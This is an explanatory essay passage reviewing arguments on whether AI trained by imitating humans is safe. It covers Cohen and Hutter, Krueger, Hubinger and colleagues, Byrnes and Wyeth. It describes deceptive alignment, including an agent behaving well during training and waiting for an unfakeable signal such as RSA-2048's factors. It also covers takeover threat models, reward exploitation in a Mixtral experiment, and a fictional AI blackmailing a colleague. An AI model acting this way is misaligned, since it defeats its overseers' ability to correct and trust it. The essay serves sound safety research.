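Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that imitation limits a model to human ability. It is a weaker objection to the persona selection model, which already compares the network to an author who must understand every character. An author can know more than David does and still write David convincingly. But the argument does undermine any inference from the character to the network, because a network that produces a kind, patient Assistant may work in a way that has nothing to do with kindness or patience.

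### How human a safe AI has to be

If the network's workings are alien, its behaviour might be too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present methods produce a mix of strange drives that happen to earn reward in training, and that these drives would lead to disaster in a powerful enough AI.

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes the worry seriously but thinks it applies mainly to AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can. Even slightly flawed human motives would be dangerous in such a system. Carlsmith would rather have developers build AI that follows instructions safely. In that kind of AI, the most important motives are those that make it refuse to deceive people or seize power, and these concern actions rather than long-term outcomes. They can be quite unlike human motives, as long as they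 make the AI refuse whenever a dangerous option comes up. Similarly, image classifiers process images differently from people and make some mistakes that no person would, but many are still reliable enough to use.

On this view, a good copy of human motives is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Alex needed to refuse to blackmail Kyle whatever its goal was, and it didn't need a better theory of American interests to do so.

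Carlsmith concedes that alien motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than people. Marks and colleagues are more hopeful about prediction because they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers can look for these traits by comparing a model's internal activity with how it represents ambitious or resentful people in ordinary text, but this method would miss a motive that no human character has.

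## Is a good imitator safe?

Many researchers worry that an advanced AI could take control from people and cause human extinction. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a system trained only to imitate people very likely wouldn't. Their argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction.
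2. An imitator that gained total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor copy of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
3. An advanced imitator will probably copy humans well.

If this is right, a more capable imitator is also safer, because it copies the person more closely. An AI with an explicit goal can become less safe as it improves, like the game player that exploits a glitch only once it is good enough to find it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts disaster from an imitator should have to justify every step of how it would happen. They want regulators to restrict AI that plans over the long term, but not to apply the same rules to imitators.

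The argument covers only the risk that an imitator takes control over humanity. People commit fraud and blackmail each other, so a good copy might too, as several language models did when they played Alex at the fictional firm. An imitator connected to nuclear weapons could launch them by mistake. The argument also doesn't cover an imitator that developers train further with reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping such a system close to an imitator isn't a reliable way to control it.

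### Rare errors

An imitator can have a low average loss and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake. Suppose people never take a certain disastrous action, but a model gives it a probability of one in a million each time it acts. This adds only about 0.000001 to the model's average log loss, too little for a developer to notice. If the model acts a billion times, it will take the action about 1,000 times. If it takes the action only in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, its loss on the demonstrations doesn't rise at all.

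Taking control of the world would require many actions that no person would take, though. Suppose a plan needs ten of them, and the model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking each. It would complete the plan about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a takeover is very unlikely to happen through accidents of this kind.

However, the errors might not be independent. A model that treats its own output as the person's may accidentally write one threatening email and then predict that the next one is from somebody who sends threats. A takeover would also be much more likely if some part of the system chose the errors for their effects. Most of the counterarguments Cohen and Hutter discuss involve something of this kind.

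*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator with a guarantee about events instead of averages. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, the guarantee limits how likely it can be with the imitator acting. The imitator meets this guarantee by underestimating the probability of every action and, with the leftover probability, asking the demonstrator what to do.

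Suppose two models of a clerk both fit the record so far. One gives a 60% chance that the clerk approves a payment and the other gives 40%, and in both the clerk otherwise refuses. The imitator could approve 40% of the time, refuse 40%, and ask the clerk the remaining 20%. If either model gave some alarming action a probability of zero, the imitator wouldn't take that action without asking.

The imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often as it learns, but it needs a demonstrator who can answer. Ordinary behavioural cloning never queries the demonstrator, so a low loss on recorded demonstrations doesn't provide this guarantee.

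### Power that nobody has had

Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter named Matthew agreed with the paper's conclusion but thought the reasoning was weak. He argued that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, so there is no record of what people would do if they could. He thought some people would certainly choose to rule everyone else.

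Grilo replied that few people want that much power. Somebody who receives $10 million would do better to invest it safely than to risk it for $10 trillion, and a good copy would share this attitude. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a copy that gained it suddenly would not be acting like a person.

Matthew answered that people gain power gradually because they can't gain it faster, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people, given the ability, would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent. Neither side had data on this, but Matthew's objection shows why we can't assume nobody would take over just because nobody has.

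Grilo argued that people seek power partly to win praise, and human extinction would leave nobody to give it. Matthew was also fairly confident that most people wouldn't want extinction, but pointed out that this extrapolates far beyond anything people have experienced. The closest historical examples are absolute rulers, some of whom caused millions of deaths but still needed people to grow food, fight and obey orders. An AI that imitated such a ruler and had total control might not need anyone, a situation the ruler never faced.

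The choice of demonstrator matters here too. Suppose one person in 1,000 would accept human extinction after gaining total control. If a developer runs 10,000 imitators, each a copy of a randomly chosen person, about ten will copy someone who would accept it. If all 10,000 copy one carefully chosen person, probably none will. But the developer can't check from the demonstrations how the chosen person would act with total control, because none of them shows a person in that position. The model would have to extrapolate from people with much less power, or from fiction.

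### Human motives or limited ability

Matthew thought imitators were probably safe because they wouldn't become extremely powerful, and didn't think human motives would make them safe if they did. There are many ways to make an AI safe by limiting what it can do. Matthew thought it was unsound to rely on weakness in the long run, and that it was little reason to build AI by imitation.

Cohen and Hutter rely partly on weakness and partly on the claim, also in their first premise, that few people would accept extinction. But an imitator can gain more power than the person it copies while still acting like that person. If a developer runs 100,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a person, together they do as much work as 5 million people. To an observer reading their emails one at a time, each might look like something a person would write, even if the group was gaining control of an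 industry.

This is a problem for the second premise. No person has ever brought about a takeover, but training only checks individual actions against the record of human decisions and does not check outcomes. If many fast copies with ordinary human ambition are enough to take control, an imitator could succeed while imitating people accurately at every step.

Grilo answered that there would be many imitators, so no single one could suddenly gain control over all the others and humanity. This is reasonable if they copy different people with conflicting interests. It is less reassuring if they all copy one person, because they would probably agree with each other more than 5 million different people do.

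Imitators with roughly human speed and numbers are safe both because their power is limited and because they imitate people's motives, so a failure of one safeguard needn't lead to disaster. As developers make them faster and more numerous, their safety depends more on those motives. The evidence about how people would behave with so much power is poor, although it is stronger that they wouldn't choose human extinction than that they wouldn't take control.

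### Learning to plan without human limits

The counterarguments are that the third premise may be false, because a system trained to copy people could turn out to be something else. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) argues that because people plan, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something close to the planning behind their decisions, but probably not exactly the same thing. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit.

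Suppose the demonstrator raises money for a charity by writing letters for an afternoon and then goes home. A planner whose only goal was to maximize the total raised over an unlimited future would have reason to keep going, gain control of more resources and stop anyone from switching it off. These goals are called instrumental because they help achieve almost any other goal. Krueger thinks a planner that differs from the human planner could easily have such goals.

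Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in four steps:

1. Doing a task optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would.
2. An imitator will find that some recorded actions are most simply described as optimal.
3. In similar situations, it will therefore act optimally instead of as a human would.
4. The optimal way to do most tasks involves taking control of humanity first.

This is stronger than Krueger's original claim that the learned planning may be inexact and might be dangerous. Krueger also acknowledged that copying mistakes might be fairly harmless and that developers might be able to rule out models that plan.

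Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. Nobody has ever acted optimally in the sense that the fourth step needs. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who first takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well. A model also has to explain all of its training data, and one that plans like a human in most situations but optimally in a few would be more complicated than one that always plans like a human.

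Where a human planner and an unlimited planner would act differently, a system trained to predict people should come to favor the human explanation. Suppose human planning takes 100 more bits to describe than unlimited planning. If each extra bit halves a model's starting probability, unlimited planning starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. But if each action in the record is 50 times as likely under human planning, 18 actions are enough to reverse this. Records of people contain millions of actions that an unlimited planner wouldn't take, such as stopping work to go home.

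A planner is harder to rule out if it has learned to go home but hasn't learned that people would also turn down a chance to seize power, because few demonstrations include such a chance. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learner will probably make a small change to its model if the change gives a better explanation. Their argument doesn't help when the model explains the demonstrations equally well with or without the change.

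Their reply therefore holds for a planner that always acts without human limits. If the planner does so only in rare situations, the answer depends on whether it is simpler to learn human restraint that applies everywhere or restraint that applies only where the record shows it. Krueger's argument doesn't establish that the second, dangerous version is simpler, so it gives reason to question whether imitation is safe, as the title does, but not to predict disaster.

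A network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning. This would be dangerous if a developer stopped training too early and deployed the network, but not during training by behavioural cloning, because the network takes no actions then.

### A planner inside the copy

In a 2023 tweet that Cohen and Hutter cite, Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person's maths or means-end reasoning must itself be capable of both. Means-end reasoning is working out which actions would achieve a goal. Cohen and Hutter turn the tweet into an argument with two premises:

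1. An imitator that can simulate people's means-end reasoning contains the ability to do such reasoning.
2. That part of the imitator will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, so it will do so.

The first premise is hard to reject, because a model that predicts an engineer's plan for a new bridge has to work out much of what the engineer would work out. The second premise isn't in the tweet, and Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt it.

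One is that an imitator needs to plan only as humans do, which they describe as a bit lazy though of pretty high quality. Simulating a planner that would use every available resource wouldn't help the imitator predict people.

The other is that making a plan differs from carrying it out. Suppose the planner has to work out how a person would get some computers manufactured, using a keyboard that can send emails and access a bank account. It produces a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something sends those emails and makes those payments. Inside the imitator, the list is only a step towards a prediction. The planner could act on the world directly only if its task were to choose what to write into the memory of the machine it runs on, and no person it is copying faces that task.

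This is a good reply to the idea that the planner would escape from the imitator. The reply matters less when a developer connects the imitator's output to a real bank account, because the system then carries out the plans it predicts. In that case, people are protected by the fact that the plans are human ones, so how safe the plans are depends on the person being copied.

Yudkowsky's later essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggests why an imitator may not contain only human planning. Someone who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make could act them out on stage without being as error-prone as you. Similarly, a good enough imitator might contain a better planner than the person it copies and use that planner to predict the person's mistakes.

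An ability that the imitator uses only for prediction doesn't give it a goal, so Cohen and Hutter have the stronger argument about pure imitation. But anyone who trains the system further or applies it to another purpose can still use that ability.

### Behaving well until training ends

A network with a goal of its own might also imitate people to keep training from changing that goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

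In one example, a robot on a small grid is supposed to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B. It will do the task five times, and its developers can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, they leave it alone, and it can go to B on the other three.

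Three conditions have to hold for this to happen. The network needs a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has to know what training selects for. It also has to expect the threat of being changed to end eventually, because otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

Cohen and Hutter object that the examples in Hubinger and colleagues' paper are about reinforcement learning, and that studying one algorithm doesn't show what another will do. This is partly right, but Hubinger and colleagues do discuss predicting people. They suggest that it might require something like human judgement inside the network, "complete with internal motives", and think this makes a network with goals more likely. But a simulated person's motives are about that person's life, and it takes a further step to get a goal about what happens to the network after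 training.

Cohen and Hutter then adapt the argument to imitators. One possible network simulates how a person might act and outputs the probabilities. Another contains an agent with its own goal. The agent believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training will change it if it copies badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. It therefore copies people well during training and tries to take control afterwards. Both networks have the same loss on the training data, so we can't use the loss to tell them apart.

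Their first objection is that an imitator doesn't need these beliefs. Each part of the network exists only because it helps to predict people, and nothing that happens after the network outputs its prediction matters for that job. An agent inside the network could predict people perfectly well without considering what happens after the next change to its parameters, or even without knowing which part of the world it is.

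Hubinger and colleagues had pointed out that a network can learn about its situation from its data. For instance, a model that forecasts technology shares might be given information about current AI, including systems like itself. This is clearly possible for language models, because their training data includes a lot of text about how developers train them. Cohen and Hutter's point is still reasonable, because a model can use this knowledge to predict the text of an article about AI without having a goal that depends on the knowledge.

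Cohen and Hutter also argue that the agent couldn't protect itself from training. Some part of the network has to predict what a person would do, and the agent's only useful job during training is to approve that prediction every time. Something much simpler could do that job, so training should replace the agent with it or turn the agent's parameters to a more useful purpose.

Even if the agent and the imitating part share parameters, Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to fade. They compare this to a network that learns to recognise both subjects in images and artists in audio recordings. If developers stop training it on audio, further training on images will gradually degrade its ability to recognise artists.

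Hubinger and colleagues instead expect the agent's goal to stay fixed, apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler networks. Once the agent does nothing in training except copy people, its goal no longer affects its outputs, so training does little to change it. Cohen and Hutter think that training would still gradually remove the agent, though they admit that this depends on the design of the network and that their argument isn't conclusive.

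Hubinger and colleagues, who describe their work as speculative, show that deceptive alignment is coherent, but not that it is likely in an imitator. Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to think it is less likely in an imitator than in a system trained to achieve something over many rounds. But their argument doesn't rule it out, because it depends partly on how quickly training removes a part of the model that doesn't make its predictions worse.

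### Attention, simulated deceivers and a story

Yudkowsky also argues, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. In Cohen and Hutter's version, which is about imitators, some part of the system has to decide what to pay attention to, and its goal is to predict accurately. That part tries to take control of humanity, because most goals are easier to achieve with control over all available resources.

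Cohen and Hutter reply that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. They add that the part that directs attention has no data in which its choices affect anything outside the computation. The simplest model of its choices' effects therefore leaves out the outside world, and an agent using that model has no reason to try to control the outside world.

Computation has some physical effects. Yudkowsky mentions the movement of a spinning hard drive, and a commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* recalls that programmers used to make large drives inch across the floor. Cohen and Hutter accept that such effects are possible. But engineers build computers so that these effects don't normally disturb anything, and a part that had never detected one wouldn't search for a way to use it. This seems right for an imitator trained on a fixed set of recordings, but it is less clear for one whose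 outputs affect the data it learns from later.

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains this approach at length. Some short programs might simulate universes that contain intelligent beings. Those beings could guess that a predictor is simulating them and output data that match what it has observed. Once the predictor relied on their output, they could insert false predictions that led people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests.

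Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler explanation is always available. The beings would have to choose a world worth influencing and then broadcast data from it. A program that picks such a world directly, without the beings, has fewer parts and makes the same predictions except for the deliberate errors. Cohen and Hutter also note that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe somebody is feeding us our experiences.

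Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI that people will build. The argument also seems to require that the beings can understand the predictor well enough to control it, using less computing power than running it would take. Participants in the discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* disagree about whether this would be remarkable or commonplace. Developers don't train neural networks by comparing every possible program, so the argument is a weak basis for predictions about these networks.

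The last argument comes from a short story, Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), about an AI takeover that uses only known machine learning methods. Cohen and Hutter take from it the idea that an imitator could conclude that its recent outputs belong to a story about the birth of a superintelligent AI, and then continue the story by taking over. They think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately, as someone did with a system called ChaosGPT.

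Even then, they argue, the imitator is copying a human author who doesn't know how to take over the world. If you wrote such a story in a document that was secretly connected to the internet, your character's actions wouldn't succeed. This is a good argument against the risk of extinction but not against the risk of lesser harm, since many authors know how blackmail works. It is also weaker if the model combines the knowledge of many authors, because the model might then be able to produce a plan that none of them could have written alone.

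### What an experiment could settle

Researchers could test Krueger's argument on a small scale. They could record simulated planners that look only a few steps ahead, train an imitator on the recordings, and then offer it a large reward that takes longer to reach. If the imitator goes after the reward, it has learned to plan without the demonstrators' limit. Researchers could also vary how often such distant rewards appear in the recordings to measure how much evidence the imitator needs to learn the limit.

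Researchers could also test whether training gradually removes a hidden agent. They could give a network a goal that it acts on only in response to a certain signal, continue training it on human data without the signal, and check how long the goal lasts. Cohen and Hutter would expect the goal to fade, while Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why it might remain. But the experiment wouldn't show how often such agents arise when nobody plants them.

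Whether a good imitator is safe depends on which networks are simplest for training to find, and "simplest" can mean having the shortest description or running fastest. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a preference for short descriptions could favour a deceptive network, because it can look up what its developers want instead of storing all of it. A preference for fast computation would count against that network, because it has to do extra computation while it watches for a chance to act. Experts can disagree about which preference will matter more in future systems even if they agree on everything a network does in training.

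The disputes about simulated deceivers and about the part that directs attention both concern which explanation of the data is simplest. In each, the competing explanations make the same predictions for everything the predictor has seen so far. Testing a small model would provide little evidence about either dispute, because a small model may be unable to represent the more elaborate explanation.

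Testing a large model has a different problem, since a deceptive agent would behave well whenever it thought it might be in training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could wait for a sign that its developers can't fake, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. Developers who don't know the factors can't include them in a test, but an agent that saw them could check them by multiplying.

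## Going beyond human ability while still copying

A perfect imitator of an engineer produces the designs the engineer would have produced. People often want more from AI, such as an engine nobody yet knows how to build. Imitation can remove human lapses and pool what many people know, but Taylor and colleagues weren't sure it would scale even to designing a new type of jet engine. To copy the engineer, a system might need a detailed model of the engineer's psychology, which could be much harder to learn than engineering itself.

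Developers can try to get more from a copy by running it faster, by copying a person who has AI help, or by copying first and adding rewards afterward. They can also have the copy consult the person when it is unsure, which lets one person supervise far more work. Each of these methods somewhat weakens the argument that a good copy of a human is safe, and adding rewards weakens it most.

### More copies, running faster

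If a design takes an engineer 1,000 hours, a copy that thinks 100 times as fast finishes it in ten hours, and 1,000 copies can work on 1,000 designs at once. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth (2025) hopes to use fast copies of people to speed up AI safety research. But only the thinking gets faster, so a month-long engine test still takes a month. Extra copies also don't help when each step depends on the one before.

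Long runs also take a copy far outside its demonstrations. In ten years, a copy running at 100 times human speed would go through 1,000 years of experience. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Wyeth why it wouldn't be enough to run a million copies of one person this way. Wyeth replied that no human has lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful copy would do. Wyeth also expects a copy to drift away from the person it copies unless it keeps studying them. A developer could restart the copy every simulated week to prevent this, but the copy would lose whatever it had learned.

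Wyeth accepts that systems trained only to imitate people would almost certainly gain less from extra computing power than current systems, which learn first from text and then from rewards. A developer who built only imitators would probably fall behind unless other developers stopped building reward-trained systems.

### Copying a person who has help

In amplification, the system imitates a person who is using AI tools, so the behavior it copies improves as the tools do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for problems too complicated for a person to solve or judge directly. The method builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones.

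*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the version of amplification that relies on imitation. In the procedure Amp(M), a person answers a question with access to a model M. The developer trains M to imitate Amp(M). The person then has a better model to use, which improves Amp(M), and the developer trains M again.

Suppose a judge has time to read ten pages and write a one-page summary. The developer first trains a model, M₀, to imitate the judge working alone, so M₀ can also summarise ten pages.

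In the first round, the judge gets a 100-page case file and splits it into ten parts. M₀ summarises each part, and the judge reads the ten summaries and writes a one-page summary of the whole file. After many such sessions, the developer trains M₁ to predict the judge's final page from the 100 pages. In the second round, the judge gets a 1,000-page file and has M₁ summarise ten parts of 100 pages each. The developer trains M₂ on the results, and M₂ can then summarise 1,000 pages. The judge still reads only ten pages per file, and nobody has to write a formula for a good summary.

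Mistakes can build up from round to round. Suppose each model introduces new errors into 2% of its summaries, the judge never notices, and one bad summary ruins the final page. M₀ fails 2% of the time. The chance that all ten of its summaries are good is only 82%, so 18% of the judge's final pages are bad. M₁ copies those pages and adds its own errors, so it fails 20% of the time. Repeating the process with M₁'s summaries produces an M₂ that fails 89% of the time.

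The judge could ask for three summaries of each part and keep what at least two of them agree on. If the mistakes were independent, M₁ would fail about 3% of the time and M₂ about 5%. But three summaries from one model will often contain the same mistake. If M₀ has learned to leave out facts that hurt a sympathetic defendant, all three summaries will leave them out, and the judge won't know anything is missing. The overview therefore has the person inspect the model in training whenever its target changes, with the current model's help. This helps only if the person and the current model can spot the fault together.

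Christiano and colleagues found that amplification could efficiently learn complex behaviour on algorithmic problems, without any outside reward. Unlike a lot of work, such problems have definite answers and divide neatly into parts. Byrnes imagines a series of people from before the invention of linear algebra, who each spend one hour trying to invent it and can pass notes to the next person. Byrnes thinks any number of them would fail, because each would need much longer than an hour to understand the notes well enough to add to them.

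### Asking when the models disagree

A copy that works mostly alone but asks for help when needed can save a person a lot of time. The imitator that sometimes asked a clerk about a payment works this way. Cohen and colleagues designed it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the person assigns, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the person.

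To find the leading models, the algorithm gives more weight to models that better predict the person's choices, then ranks the models by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the developer chooses.

For example, suppose four models of a judge have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The imitator drops the last model, because 1% is less than 0.05 times 100%. Under the other three models, the judge has a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of granting a request, and so a 10%, 20% and 50% chance of refusing it. The imitator therefore grants the request 50% of the time, refuses it 10% of the time, and asks the judge the remaining 40% of the time.

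If one of the kept models is exactly right about the person, the imitator's chance of taking any given action on its own is never higher than the person's chance of taking that action. The chance that the right model is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that chance is at least 99%.

A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but it also makes it ask more questions. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how much it asks. If θ is the probability of asking at each decision and A is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all decisions, forever, is at most

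A × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions and the values above, the limit is about 5 × 10³¹. That is high enough for the imitator to query a person about every decision any court will ever make, so the limit is little help in estimating how much human input it would need in practice.

Their simulation is more encouraging. A travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if they see strong evidence that somebody has misjudged their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models of the agent. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, with about 12,300 requests expected. The imitator asked an average of 487 questions, so the agent had to handle only about 4% of the requests. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

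However, the researchers had put the right model of the agent on the list, which nobody can do for a real person. Taylor and colleagues describe earlier "Knows What It Knows" learners, which answer only when all their remaining hypotheses agree. These learners similarly rely on the right hypothesis being in the set they start with, and efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses.

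A developer could approximate the method by training several neural networks and asking the person whenever the networks disagree. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. Networks that learned from the same records might all make the same mistake, and because they would agree, the person would not be asked.

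### Rewards with a penalty for straying

Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond what its demonstrators would do, because it reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward. OpenAI combined it with imitation in InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to users' requests. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the model's score, which was predicted from contractors' rankings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

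A model trained this way can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so OpenAI added a penalty for straying from the model that had learned by imitation. For an answer y to a request x, the training mainly maximised the average of

r(x, y) − λ ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the predicted score, π is the model in training, π₀ is the imitator, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence from the new model to the imitator.

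The best policy under this formula multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose λ is 0.2, and the imitator solves a hard maths problem 1% of the time. If r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else, the new model solves the problem 60% of the time. Any answer that had zero probability under the imitator still has zero probability. The new model can therefore be far better than the imitator while giving only answers the imitator might have given.

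The penalty protects against small errors in the reward much better than against large ones. Suppose the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward and earns a reward of 3. The new model would then give that answer 57% of the time.

The strongest AI systems of 2026 get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after imitation. In an early measurement, from DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 models, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised its score on a difficult maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. Some of this gain may be ability that the base model already had but rarely used, like a solution it finds 1% of the time, but either way these systems are no longer pure imitators.

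### Close to the copy, far from the person

The penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the person. Suppose a person never sends threats, but the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of sending one. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Cohen and colleagues prove a more worrying result about the idealised predictor from Christiano's 2016 argument, a predictor that gives shorter programs more weight. For every program that models the person, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. The record contains no such event, so it provides no evidence against the longer program.

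If describing the switch takes 50 extra bits, the twin has at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of the original program's weight, or about one part in 10¹⁵. A system trained with rewards can behave like the person until the event and then act as the twin would. This adds a one-off divergence of at most about 35 (50 × ln 2), which averages out to 0.000035 per word over a million words.

More human data barely helps, because it rules out only twins that would already have switched. There is always another simple event that hasn't happened yet and could trigger a switch. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

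Nobody can build the ideal predictor, and the danger also depends on the system being able to find a harmful way to get nearly the maximum reward. But the researchers tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. They had Mixtral play a student in a written conversation and trained a second system, built on Mixtral's predictions, to play the teacher. The teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, based on how positive another model rated the reply. The researchers strictly limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation.

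With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to output nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With a limit of 10, it produced empty output less reliably. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral the better teacher 89% of the time against the limit-20 version and 85% against the limit-10 version.

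A total divergence limit of 10 is roughly enough for the trained teacher to routinely do something that Mixtral would do in one conversation out of 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the trained teacher was further from real people than from Mixtral. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, after which staying silent added little. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence rather than the average per word.

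This experiment is good evidence that a fairly tight limit still allows behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It isn't evidence of a catastrophe, because silence is harmless and the reward was crude.

The penalty can also be too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that this happens when an imitator is overconfident in situations far from its demonstrations. Suppose an imitator predicts a steering angle as a bell curve, and reinforcement learning shifts the curve by 0.1 degrees without changing its width. The divergence is 0.5 if the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, but 50 if overconfidence narrows it to 0.01 degrees, so the penalty for the same small correction is 100 times as large.

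Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the one that asks questions. This imitator's probabilities are never higher than the person's, so a system that stays within a given divergence of the imitator also stays within that divergence of the person. They summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They expect the resulting system to be decently superhuman, though less capable than one without the divergence limit. It would sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting, and nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

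### Can a copy keep learning?

Wyeth argues that copying a person is the easiest way to build an AI that shares that person's values. Any such AI must understand in detail what the person wants and also care about it. Getting an AI to care is surprisingly hard as a separate step, but a faithful copy doesn't need that step because it already acts on the person's values.

Wyeth doesn't think a large neural network trained to imitate people is safe by default. Predicting someone can take more intelligence than being them, as Yudkowsky argued, so the network might turn into something cleverer than a copy. Wyeth suggests making prediction easier by giving the network recordings of the person's brain activity. Since the network might just read off a choice the person had already made, the developer would gradually give it older recordings. Wyeth would also train the network from scratch, so it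 probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the person.

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, objects that a copy of this kind wouldn't learn as people do. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict the moves of a game-playing program while the program improves from random play over a million rounds by changing its own parameters. The developer then freezes the network's parameters and lets it play. Byrnes thinks the network couldn't go on improving as the program did, because it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to the program's parameters without changing its own. Similarly, a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning that happened during that month.

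The developer could let the copy's parameters change as it runs. Byrnes replies that there must then be a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and that errors will accumulate unless the choice depends on whether the ideas work. A test of whether they work is in effect a goal, and the longer the system learns from it, the more its behaviour comes from that goal rather than from the people it copied. For example, suppose an agent learns Pac-Man from players who are all kind to the ghosts, and the developer then trains it to raise its score. Byrnes expects it to stop being kind very quickly.

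Byrnes and Wyeth also argued about AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose its developers stop training it at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and train another network on the full record of how it got there. Byrnes was sure that the second network, with its parameters frozen, couldn't continue the process to 3500, far beyond any human, and Wyeth agreed. Byrnes then asked why extrapolating the way people make scientific discoveries should be any easier. Wyeth answered that future imitation methods could do both, as long as the imitator of AlphaZero could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero did.

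Another participant suggested that a language model could carry out AlphaZero's method in writing. It would write down a position, explore likely moves, revise its estimate of who is winning, and train on the revised estimate. Byrnes mostly accepted this, but pointed out that the method still needs a procedure for changing the model's parameters. That procedure trains the model on the results of a search, so it isn't copying AlphaZero or anyone else.

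Commenters on Byrnes's post argued that a model with frozen parameters could learn by writing notes to itself. In reply, Byrnes imagined a model trained only on text from before linear algebra existed. Given a linear algebra textbook, the model would have to work out the whole book again for every word it wrote, and its own notes would be as unintelligible to it as the book. A person could learn the subject in weeks or months because their brain changes as they study. One commenter replied that a model might learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that suit it unusually well, and that much AI research doesn't require new concepts as deep as those of linear algebra.

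Nobody has run this experiment. The achievements of current systems don't answer the question, because those systems have learned from rewards as well as from people, and their training text covers nearly every existing field.

Byrnes has a strong case against relying on a frozen copy to make discoveries for centuries. His case is weaker against Wyeth's proposal, in which the copy learns by imitation how the person's brain would change, then changes its own parameters in the same way. People learn from success and failure all their lives, and most still care about other things, so learning from results doesn't have to erase a person's values. Byrnes attributes this to human social instincts, which Wyeth's copy would have to acquire along with the way people learn. No existing method is known to do that.

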